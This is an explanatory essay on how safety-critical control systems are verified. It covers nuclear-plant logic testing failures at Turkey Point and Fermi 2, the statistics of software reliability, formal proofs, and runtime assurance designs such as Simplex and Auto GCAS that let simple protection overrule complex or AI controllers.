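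A single run under normal conditions would leave most of the design untested. The NRC calls for testing the protection logic in all combinations and checking that it fails safely when power is lost. Emergency equipment should start in the right order on both the normal and the emergency supply, and at the highest and lowest design voltages. Supporting systems, such as cooling and ventilation, should work with the fewest working components the design allows. Running one train with the other out of service directly checks that the running train can work alone and that the two do not share a power supply by mistake.

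The staff want safety systems to work in "all expected operating configurations or modes", including test and maintenance modes. For the containment building, they want a test run in the configuration technicians will use for routine testing, because that configuration might open an unintended path for air. A careful test writer will do the same for control logic by sending a real demand during each test mode, at more than one point in the mode. FPL ran such tests at Turkey Point only after the failure.

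The last steps return the plant to its state before the test, because a forgotten bypass can disable the function that the team has just shown to work. Teams keep a log of temporary wires, bypasses and changed valve positions, and tick off each one as they remove or restore it. The IAEA wants the procedure to include a separate step for each removal. Both agencies warn that temporary arrangements can also invalidate the test itself, because the team is then not testing the plant as built.

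### Overlapping tests and the gaps between them

Some chains cannot be tested from end to end in a single run. For example, certain reactors have valves that an explosive charge opens once, to release pressure in an emergency. The NRC lets the owner remove the charge, trigger the control circuit and check the electrical signal at the valve. Technicians then fire a sample of the charges in a test rig. Together, the two tests cover the whole chain.

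Partial tests like these must overlap. Along the chain from the sensor to the final device, each test must share at least one part with the next. If one test ends at a part and the next begins at the part after it, every part has passed a test, but nobody has tested the joint between those two parts.

NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), also known as Generic Letter 96-01, describes a gap of this kind at Fermi 2, Detroit Edison's reactor in Michigan. Staff found it on 15 July 1994 while reviewing the test procedures for the pumps that remove leftover heat from the reactor. One procedure covered the instrument side of the pumps' start circuit and another covered the electrical side, but neither covered the conductors joining them.

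By November the staff had found many more deficiencies, and not all of them were missing links. Several routes through the emergency cooling logic could start a diesel generator, but the tests did not try each route separately, so a test could pass even if one route had failed. Two signals could start an emergency cooling system, and the test did not distinguish between them. Nobody had checked that a breaker would not close when the voltage was too low. Some acceptance limits allowed performance outside the limits in the plant's licence.

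Other reactors had similar problems to Fermi's. The NRC had sent five notices about inadequate logic tests between 1988 and 1993, and in March 1995 it sent a sixth, covering Fermi and five other reactors. In January 1996 it asked every US operator to compare the drawings of its main safety logic, including parallel paths, interlocks, bypasses and inhibits, with its test procedures. The NRC estimated that each response would take about 2,000 hours of work.

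When the plants ran the full tests, the circuits usually worked, and the NRC knew of no real event in which an inadequate test had left a safety system unavailable. It still judged the gaps in testing significant, because a broken part in an untested section could go unnoticed for a long time.

Fermi's staff found the first gap by reading procedures. A test cannot reveal what its author left out, so someone also needs to compare the test programme with the drawings. At Turkey Point, this comparison would probably have shown that the faulty inhibit needed testing, but it might not have suggested the order of events that made the inhibit stick.

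### Hold points, exceptions and signatures

A hold point is a stage at which work stops until named people have reviewed the results and agreed to continue. For a pressurised-water reactor, the NRC wants at least three hold points, at about 25%, 50% and 75% of full power. The IAEA gives typical steps of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. In many countries the regulator must also authorise major steps such as loading the fuel.

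If neutron readings during fuel loading differ from the predictions, the IAEA wants loading to stop until the staff have found the reason. If the chain reaction changes unexpectedly during the first startup, the staff should shut the reactor down at once. These rules are useful because people write them before the pressure to finish begins. Owners have typically allowed at least nine months for testing before fuel loading and three months for the startup tests, and the NRC expects a justification for a much shorter programme.

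When a result or a step departs from the procedure, the team records a test exception. Someone then has to decide whether the fault lies in the plant, the procedure or the measuring equipment. During Turkey Point's integrated test of Unit 3 in May 1994, the site engineers resolved several exceptions. The team also repeated sections of the train A test to verify the data, a decision NRC inspectors called conservative.

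An owner can also resolve a mismatch by changing the design to fit the result, which is sometimes reasonable. For factories that process nuclear fuel, NRC's *Inspection of Digital Instrumentation and Control (DI&C) System/Software Design* (2025) tells inspectors to still look for a nonconformance report. If the owner leaves the equipment as it is, the report needs an adequate justification. Without the report, an owner could turn a failed test into a pass and leave no record of the failure.

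The NRC wants owners to retest any system that goes back to the builders, or is maintained or modified, during or after preoperational testing. In its 1996 letter, the NRC calls for a full functional test of any change to safety logic and warns owners not to rely on routine periodic tests, which check whether equipment still works as it did before and may never exercise a path that the change created. A retest after a failure should also recreate the conditions in which the failure happened, but the test of Turkey Point's pump circuit after the May 1994 failure did not.

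Several people have to sign before and after a test. Staff with the right technical background write and review the procedure, and a designated manager approves it. For startup tests, NRC inspectors check that the operations managers have reviewed every procedure, whoever wrote it, and that the plant's safety review committee has approved those that require its approval. The NRC expects copies about 60 days in advance, but its examination does not count as approval. Under the IAEA's scheme, representatives of the commissioning group and the operating organisation jointly review the results after each stage. The operating organisation then decides whether to continue, with the regulator's agreement where national rules require it.

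Turkey Point carried out a thorough readiness review before Unit 3 restarted in May 1994. The engineer for each system completed a checklist, every department head signed a letter, the plant's safety committee reviewed the restart and the general manager made the final decision. The NRC inspectors thought the process was effective. But the people who signed were confirming only that known problems had been dealt with, and the reactor went critical on 17 May with the latch error still in all four sequencers.

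### A worked example: a high-pressure trip

A hypothetical chemical plant has a vessel that can safely hold 22 bar. In the worst case the hazard analysts can foresee, the pressure rises by 0.2 bar per second. The trip is set at 20 bar, which leaves 10 seconds to shut the feed valve. The designers allow 1 second for the sensor and its sensing line, 0.5 seconds for the logic and 6 seconds for the valve. The total is 7.5 seconds, which leaves a margin of 2.5 seconds.

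A valve closes when at least two of three pressure channels, A, B and C, vote to close it. Each channel can be above or below the setpoint, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations of inputs. The valve must close in four of them, the three in which exactly two channels vote to close it and the one in which all three do. It must stay open in the other four.

The voting circuit uses relays with contacts in three parallel branches, and current through any branch holds the valve open. Each branch contains contacts from two channels (A and B, A and C, or B and C). When a channel trips, its contacts open. This breaks two branches, but the third keeps the valve open. If any two channels trip, all three branches break and a spring closes the valve.

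The first part of the test sheet fixes the conditions:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The feed valve shuts within 10 s when any two channels pass 20 bar, and stays open when only one does |
| Initial state | Nitrogen in the vessel and feed line, valve open, all channels in service, no bypasses or temporary wires |
| Demand | Runs 1–7: a hand pump raises the pressure at the chosen sensors. Run 8: nitrogen raises the vessel itself to 21 bar |
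| Measurement | Time from the pressure passing 20 bar to the valve being fully shut, accurate to 0.1 s, with a technician watching the valve |
| Limits | Pass: up to 7.5 s. Exception: above 7.5 s and up to 9.9 s. Fail: above 9.9 s, or the wrong response |
| Hold point | All of runs 1–8 must pass before run 9 |

The upper limit is 9.9 seconds because the timer could be wrong by 0.1 seconds. A time between 7.5 and 9.9 seconds would meet the safety requirement but exceed the design budget, so the designers would have to explain it. Run 8 is included because the hand pump bypasses the sensing lines.

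The team then tries the eight combinations:

| Run | Channels above 20 bar | Required | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Stays open | Stayed open | Pass |
| 2 | A | Stays open | Stayed open | Pass |
| 3 | B | Stays open | Stayed open | Pass |
| 4 | C | Stays open | Stayed open | Pass |
| 5 | A and B | Closes | Closed in 6.7 s | Pass |
| 6 | A and C | Closes | Closed in 6.8 s | Pass |
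| 7 | B and C | Closes | Stayed open | **Fail** |
| 8 | A, B and C | Closes | Closed in 6.9 s | Pass |

An electrician finds a short wire across channel B's contact in the A-and-B branch, left over from an earlier test. Channel A alone can now keep that branch live, so the valve closes only if A trips together with B or C. At the failure rate used earlier, 1 in 100 for each channel, the wire raises the chance that the trip fails from about 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

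Run 8, which passed, is the most realistic of the eight because a real rise in pressure would reach all three sensors. A team that ran only this test would have put the plant into service while a single channel could still disable the trip.

The electrician removes the wire. Because the work could have disturbed other contacts in the cabinet, the team repeats all eight runs, which pass. It then moves on to faults, maintenance and less convenient conditions:

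| Run | Condition | Required | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Control power fails with no demand, then returns | Closes, and stays shut until an operator resets it | Closed in 6.0 s and stayed shut | Pass |
| 10 | Channel A loses its cable, then B passes 20 bar | Closes | Closed in 6.8 s | Pass |
| 11 | Channel C is under maintenance, then A passes 20 bar | Closes | Closed in 6.7 s | Pass |
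| 12 | B and C pass 20 bar with full flow through the valve | Closes | Closed in 8.3 s | **Exception** |
| 13 | All three pass 20 bar during a stroke test | Closes | Closed in 12.4 s | **Fail** |

The required result in run 11 depends on how the designers chose to treat a channel under maintenance, so the test's author needs to know their choice. This plant follows the usual practice of tripping that channel, so either of the other two can close the valve. *Electrical Systems* (2021), a chapter of Turkey Point's safety analysis, describes the opposite choice for detectors that raise an alarm when one phase of a transformer's supply is lost. They normally vote two out of three, and if one channel is out of service, both of the others must agree. Under that rule the valve in run 11 should stay open, and one more dead channel would disable the trip.

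In run 12 the sensor took 0.9 seconds and the logic 0.3, but the valve took 7.1 seconds to close against the flow. The total of 8.3 seconds is within the safety limit, but the margin has shrunk from 2.5 seconds to 1.7. The designers can fit a stronger spring or accept the slower valve and record why. If they accept it, they should consider how much slower the valve may get as it ages.

The stroke test in run 13 is a routine check in which a small controller moves the valve a tenth of the way to show that it has not stuck. The demand arrived early in the cycle, and the controller held the valve for another 5.5 seconds before letting it close. In a real emergency, the vessel would have exceeded 22 bar by then. If the demand had arrived with less than 3 seconds of the cycle left, the total time would have stayed within 9.9 seconds and the run would not have failed. The procedure therefore has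 to specify when in the cycle the demand arrives.

The designers rewire the trip so that it releases the valve directly, whatever the stroke controller is doing. This changes the last link in every trip, so the team repeats runs 5 to 13. Run 13 now takes 7.0 seconds. The test leader signs for the results, the designers sign their justification for run 12, and the plant manager signs to accept the system.

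Only one of the three problems, the delay in run 13, could be found only by testing the whole chain, because it appeared only when the trip circuit, the stroke controller and the valve worked together. A test of the relays alone would have found the stray wire, if it was already there, and a test of the valve alone under full flow would have shown that it was slow.

The team also chose its thirteen runs from a much larger set. Combining the eight input patterns with flow on or off, a stroke test on or off, and main or backup power gives 64 possible runs, and varying when the demand arrives would add more.

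## The view that analysis must come first because tests cover too little

The thirteen runs in the chemical plant example came from at least 64 possible ones, and most control software has far more. A device with 20 inputs, each with 10 settings, has 10²⁰ combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Supporters of analysis conclude that most of the confidence in such a system has to come from reasoning about its design, which can cover a whole class of cases at once.

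Engineers can test a bridge with only a sample of its possible loads because it responds smoothly. If it holds ten tonnes, it will hold nine. Software lacks this continuity, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A tiny change in an input can send the program down a different path, so passing a test at one setting is weak evidence that the program will work at the next. Engineers also cannot build in a margin by testing at twice the normal stress, because software failures come from particular combinations of events and seldom from too much of any one thing.

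### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, a team needs enough tests that a system as bad as *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
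- *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a system that runs continuously, *p* is the failure rate per hour and *n* is the number of hours.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 100 demands | About 300 demands |
| Below 1 failure in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 demands |
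| Below 1 failure in 100,000 hours | About 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| Below 1 failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

These figures assume that every test passes. If one fails, the team needs about 4.7/*p* tests in total to support the same claim. If engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program and strictly should restart the count, because a bad correction can make the program much worse. The test demands must also resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions, and the testers must be able to recognise a wrong response.

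Testing can support the modest claims. For *Development of a Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, a 2014 draft report for the NRC, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues tested the system that controls an experimental cooling loop at a test reactor in Idaho. They drew 10,000 accident scenarios from the plant's risk analysis, drawing the more likely ones more often. A computer model of the loop calculated what the sensors would read in each scenario. The team fed those readings into real control equipment to see whether it would call for a reactor shutdown at the right time, and found no failures.

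The team started by assuming that every failure probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and calculated a mean of 1 in 10,000. Another common starting assumption halves that figure, and the formula above gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 10,000. A bigger uncertainty is how realistic the tests were. The control system normally receives a few hundred signals, but the team supplied only 14 and set the rest to dummy values. The computer model also left out parts of the plant.

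*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, though probably not in all. Ashmore thinks engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

The best-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini did not think it unreasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

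In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

One possible shortcut is to test, repair each fault and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely cause failures.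 Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. A team also can't show by experiment that its own versions are independent enough. If shared failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal none.

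Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet even their target. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them. An emergency system that faces only a few demands in its life seems closer to the slow case, but each test may have to cover the state of the program as well as the demand, as the Turkey Point sequencers showed.

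Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argued that an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. To claim that the system will more likely than not survive a billion hours, the observer therefore needs to have seen a billion hours of failure-free operation, unless they had good reason to trust the system beforehand.

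Supporters of analysis want to supply that reason, but a strong enough one is hard to justify. Suppose a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects. If we know nothing else, the expected chance that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is 1 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody at the time could validate the strictest targets for complex software by any means, including analysis.

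Regulators have approved such systems anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes an official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

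### The odds of finding the Turkey Point errors by test

The same formula gives the number of randomly timed tests needed for a 95% chance of triggering a known error at least once. The probabilities below come from FPL's assumptions in its event report, NRC's *Part 21 Report* (1995).

| Error | Chance per randomly timed test | Tests for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Latch, signal from the sequencer's own train | 4 in 16 | 11 |
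| Latch, signal from the other reactor | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 480-volt breakers, half-second window | 1 in 120 | About 360 |
| Containment spray pump, 60-millisecond window | 1 in 2,000 (0.0005) | About 6,000 |

At one test a day, 6,000 tests would take more than 16 years. Even a test that fell within the timing window might not reveal the spray-pump error, because the window is about as narrow as the normal variation in relay and sequencer timing. FPL doubted that anyone could reproduce the failure repeatedly, even with sophisticated timing equipment.

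Integrated tests therefore had a fair chance of finding the latch error and almost none of finding the spray-pump error, which consultants found by reading the software documents. But reading can also make testing far more efficient. An engineer who notices that the spray pump's time slot closes at 13 seconds can vary when the pressure signal arrives over the last half second of the slot, in steps of 20 milliseconds. Two or three of the roughly 25 runs this takes will fall within the window.

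### What analysis does instead

In a failure modes and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each part can fail and works out the consequences. FPL drew up a table of this kind after the failed test. If a pipe broke on a sequencer's own train and the sequencer did not respond, its high-pressure and low-pressure injection pumps would not start automatically, and neither would some cooling fans and cooling-water pumps. If very high containment pressure followed, the spray pump would not start either. If the break was on the other reactor, only the high-pressure pump would fail to start automatically.

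Operators can use such a table to see what they would have to start by hand. However, a team compiling one normally begins with a part that breaks and considers one failure at a time. No part of the sequencer had broken, and FPL's engineers knew to write "sequencer does not respond" only because they had just seen it happen.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from commands instead of parts. The analysts name the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask what would happen if it:

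- did not come when needed
- came when it should not
- came too early, too late or out of order
- stopped too soon or went on too long

They then look for reasons why the controller might behave that way, such as a wrong belief about the state of the plant.

All three Turkey Point errors fit these questions. The latch withheld a start command, the spray pump's start pulse stopped too soon, and the breakers' closing pulse came while an opening pulse was still present. Matching a method to known errors is easy, so this is only weak evidence that an STPA team would have found them. Still, the questions lead analysts to consider timing and working parts that interact badly, which the original reviewers overlooked. The answers depend on how well the analysts understand the system.

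In model checking, engineers describe the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and state a property that must always hold. A program then checks that property in every state the model can reach. The simplified latch logic has three on-off values: the simulated signal, the real signal and the latch. Of their eight combinations, five can occur. The required property is that a real signal must start the pump whenever no self-test is under way.

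If all three values start as off and one signal changes at a time, the checker reports a violation in three steps: the simulated signal comes on, the real signal comes on, and the simulated signal goes off. The designer and the verifier both missed this sequence.

Real systems are much harder to check. Each extra on-off value doubles the number of combinations, so 100 such values have about 10³⁰ combinations. Programs that check the model can handle many states as a group, and engineers also simplify the model, but in doing so they may leave out the detail that matters. Engineers could not find the spray-pump error using a model without a clock.

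A formal proof can cover infinitely many states, which no set of tests can do. Suppose a controller fills a tank and may run the pump only when the level is below 8 metres. The pump adds at most 0.1 metres in each control cycle, and nothing else fills the tank. A proof can show that if the level starts below 8 metres, it never rises above 8.1. If the level is below 8 metres, one cycle can take it no higher than 8.1. If it is between 8 and 8.1, the pump stays off and the level does not rise. So if the level is at most 8.1 metres at the start of a cycle, it is at most 8.1 at the end, and therefore after any number of cycles.

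### How many conditions it takes to trigger a failure

Supporters of testing reasonably reply that most of the 10²⁰ combinations may not matter. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions had to coincide to trigger known software failures. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012), Kuhn, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a failure that required two conditions, an altitude adjustment set to 0 metres and a flow rate set to less than 2.2 litres a minute.

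Kuhn and his colleagues compared how many conditions had to combine to trigger failures in several kinds of software. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the reported failures, and none required more than six. In 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, they again found no failure that required more than a handful of conditions.

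This greatly reduces the number of tests. In the device with 20 inputs, each test sets all 20 at once, so it covers 4,845 groups of four inputs. Each group has 10⁴ possible settings, so at least 10,000 tests are needed. That minimum cannot be reached, and the researchers estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four settings. Covering every combination of six would take at least a million. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, still recommends covering combinations of four to six, and cautions that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

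The evidence has gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls included enough detail to count the conditions. On a NASA spacecraft's planning software, testing pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. The surveys also count only failures that somebody noticed, so they may under-represent faults that need many conditions. However, Kuhn and colleagues expected failures in released products to need rarer combinations than failures found during development, but did not find this in their data.

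Timing is a more serious problem for control systems. The researchers warn that the method may work less well for real-time software, where the order of events matters. The latch error needed only a few conditions, such as the self-test step and the type of signal, but they had to occur in the right order. The spray-pump error depended only on when the pressure signal arrived. A tester cannot try every possible arrival time and would group the times into ranges. The natural choice is to treat the slot from 11 to 13 seconds as one range and test one value from it. That value would have had about a 3% chance of landing in the window.

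### What a proof leaves out

Littlewood and Strigini objected to relying on proofs, partly because people and software tools make mistakes in them. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. Their more fundamental objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

In the tank example, the proof assumes that the level sensor is accurate, that the pump stops immediately on command, and that no water enters by another route. If the sensor sticks at 7 metres, the tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. An integrated test with real water could expose a pump that keeps running for several seconds after the stop command, which is one reason regulators want tests to check the assumptions behind an analysis.

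A proof that a program meets its specification also doesn't show that the specification is correct. FPL's requirement for the self-test was correct, so a formal check of the logic against it could have exposed the latch error. In many of the HSE's incidents, the specification itself was wrong, so a program proved to meet it would still have done the wrong thing. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where this was yet true.

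The cost of proofs has also limited their use, but AI is beginning to lower it. AI models can now write many of the detailed steps that specialists used to write by hand, and a separate program can check each one. This largely solves the problem of mistakes in proofs, because engineers need to trust the checker but not the AI model. People who understand the plant are still needed for the specification. If an AI model writes that too, it may include a property that is easy to prove and omit the one that matters, and the checker cannot detect the omission.

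In NRC's *Research Information Letter 1001*, a panel of software safety experts advised independently checking what automated tools produce, because a tool can introduce kinds of defects that designers and regulators have never encountered.

### The industry's reply from operating records

The nuclear industry argues that worry about hidden software errors is out of proportion to experience. For evidence, *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the US industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, relies mainly on a review by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI examined control platforms whose makers had developed the software to the second-highest of the four levels in IEC 61508, and found no evidence of a software common-cause failure in more than 1.6 billion hours of operation.

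If these hours were all comparable and every failure were known, the formula above would put the failure rate below about two per billion hours, with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli's calculation shows why no single developer could get evidence like this before release, but such evidence can accumulate across thousands of installed copies.

The main limit is that the record covers platform software, the general-purpose part that a manufacturer supplies to many customers. Each plant adds its own application software, such as the rules for when to start a pump. NEI extrapolates from platform to application software on the grounds that developers can follow the same standard for both. But all three Turkey Point errors were in application logic. The controllers came from Allen-Bradley, a large industrial supplier, and their successful use elsewhere would not have been evidence about a program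 that only FPL used.

Operating hours are also a poor measure for a protection controller, which may run for ten years without facing a real demand. The total combines different platforms, so each has a shorter record.

The record also depends on people recognising failures. Ladkin (2016) argues in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that statistical claims from past use need detailed logs of all the relevant conditions, with no failures and no masked failures. Turkey Point's staff attributed the pump failure of May 1994 to an intermittent fault they could not reproduce, so a survey of their records that summer would probably have shown no software failure.

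According to the NRC's research letter, some in the industry claimed that identical software in four redundant trains was not a significant common cause of failure, because the developers had built in precautions. NRC staff rejected this argument because they thought the evidence was insufficient.

### Combining analysis with tests

Analysis and testing can support each other in the same calculation. Strigini and Povyakalo developed a way to combine evidence that a program has no faults with evidence about how often it fails. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to check a theory of this kind.

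Suppose that after a thorough analysis engineers are 90% confident that a program is free of faults. The chance that a fault will never cause it to fail is then at least 90%, however long it runs. Suppose also that a faulty program would have a 20% chance of passing the tests. If this program passes, their confidence that it is free of faults rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98%.

The gain depends on the kind of fault the engineers fear. A program whose only fault was the spray-pump error would pass ten randomly timed tests 99.5% of the time, so passing them would leave the 90% almost unchanged. The 90% is a judgement that few organisations have the records to justify.

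British nuclear practice requires both kinds of evidence for software-based devices that a plant buys ready-made. EDF Energy (2024) describes two "legs". In the first, engineers assess how the manufacturer developed the device and do extra work to make up for any gaps they find. The second consists of independent checks, which can include automated analysis of the code, statistical tests and commissioning tests.

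The NRC's expert panel reached a similar view. Its ten members, chosen from more than 30 specialists interviewed in seven countries, held that neither testing nor an audit of the development process could give adequate assurance on its own. They wanted several kinds of evidence, with an explicit argument that the remaining uncertainty would not endanger the plant. If a developer cannot show this, the letter calls for other protective measures that do not depend on the complex software.

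## The view that protection should be simple and separate from the AI

If nobody can show that a complex controller is safe, engineers can add a separate, much simpler system, verify it thoroughly, and let it overrule the controller. Advocates of this approach argue that people then need to trust only the simple system.

In May 2016 Auto GCAS, a system of this kind that prevents collisions with the ground, saved a student pilot over Arizona. The student passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

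*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses Auto GCAS as its main example of runtime assurance, the general name for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and override unsafe ones. A person was flying the F-16, but the protection would work the same way with a neural network in control, because it depends on the aircraft's path and not on how the controller chooses its commands. Verifying the protection therefore gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself.

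### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the best-known design, the Simplex architecture. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in pacemakers and avionics. The design has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which does the everyday work
- a backup controller, which only has to keep the system safe and is simple enough to verify
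- a monitor, which follows the state of the system and the controller's commands
- a switch, which decides whose command reaches the equipment

A monitor that waits until the system breaks a limit may act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check that the system stays within a smaller set of safe states, from which the backup can keep it within its limits indefinitely.

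In each control cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the untrusted controller's command would lead to. If that state is safe, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise it sends the backup's command. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe, because either the monitor has checked the next state or the backup is in control, and the backup by definition keeps a safe system safe. This holds regardless of the quality of the untrusted controller.

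For a simple system, designers can calculate the safe states in advance. For a more complicated one, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends in a safe state. Auto GCAS compares its predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map and starts the recovery when that path is about to meet the ground.

Other designs, called safety filters, adjust a command instead of replacing it, usually by choosing the safe command closest to the controller's original. Experts disagree about which approach is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering, or rapid jumps between commands, with switching, while Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues associate it with filters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). Jäger's team built a Simplex system for mobile robots that can switch between several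 backups. It stayed safe both when the team injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples did the steering.

### A worked example: stopping before a wall

Suppose an AI system drives a warehouse truck straight towards a wall at 4 metres per second. The brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so the braking distance is 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres.

A monitor that acted 4 metres from the wall would be too late. It checks the truck ten times a second, so 0.1 seconds may pass before it notices a problem, and the brakes take another 0.5 seconds to grip. Meanwhile, the AI may be commanding full acceleration, which adds 1 metre per second every second. In the worst case:

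- during the 0.6 seconds of delay, the truck travels 4 × 0.6 + ½ × 1 × 0.6² = 2.58 metres
- its speed rises to 4 + 1 × 0.6 = 4.6 metres per second
- braking then takes 4.6² / (2 × 2) = 5.29 metres

The total is 7.87 metres, nearly twice the braking distance. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

| Speed at the last check | Braking distance alone | Distance including delay and acceleration |
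|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 3.1 m |
| 4 m/s | 4.0 m | 7.9 m |
| 6 m/s | 9.0 m | 14.7 m |

With the 4-metre limit, the truck would hit the wall at about 3.9 metres per second, hardly slower than when the monitor last checked it.

The result also depends on the floor. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the truck needs 13.2 metres to stop. If the designers set the limit for a wet floor, the truck will brake too early on dry days, and staff may be tempted to disable the monitor.

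The designers of Auto GCAS took seriously the risk that pilots would turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. The system's requirements rank preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

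### Separation in process plants

The IEC 61511 standard applies the same principle to chemical plants and refineries. It requires the everyday controls to be separate enough from the shutdown system that they cannot compromise it, unless the owner builds those controls to the standard's safety requirements.

The standard also limits the credit an owner can claim for ordinary controls. If the controls help to prevent an accident, engineers may assume that they reduce the risk by a factor of 10 at most, compared with 1,000 or more for a rigorously built shutdown system. If a failure of the controls could start the accident, engineers may not assume that it happens less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

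An AI controller that runs the process belongs among the ordinary controls, and these limits apply however well it has performed. Its quality still matters. Suppose the shutdown system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time it is needed. If a controller drives the plant to a dangerous pressure once in ten years, an explosion would happen about once in 10,000 years. If an erratic AI controller did the same thing every month, an explosion would happen about once in 83 years.

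The same multiplication makes even modest protection useful. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they knew it was 98% reliable. If that means it works 98 out of every 100 times it is needed, it falls far short of aviation's targets for catastrophic failures but would still prevent 98% of the crashes it was designed for.

### Diversity in nuclear plants

A protection system can have latent flaws of its own, so nuclear regulators have also asked for a backup. Under the policy the NRC adopted in 1993, applicants must analyse possible common-cause failures in digital systems for each event in the plant's safety analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the 1993 policy required a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that would protect the plant. The applicant also had to explain why the same flaw was unlikely to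 affect the backup.

NEI, which represents the nuclear industry, complained in 2020 that owners had only two approved ways to rule out a common-cause failure: diverse equipment, or extensive testing that was feasible only for simple devices. It also said owners were reluctant to replace obsolete safety equipment with digital systems because they lacked approved guidance.

In August 2022, the head of the NRC's staff asked the agency's commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations to justify their level of protection, which could include designs with no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners approved the change with edits in May 2023 and gave the staff a year to finish the guidance. The NRC issued that guidance in May 2024 as *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), the ninth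 revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19.

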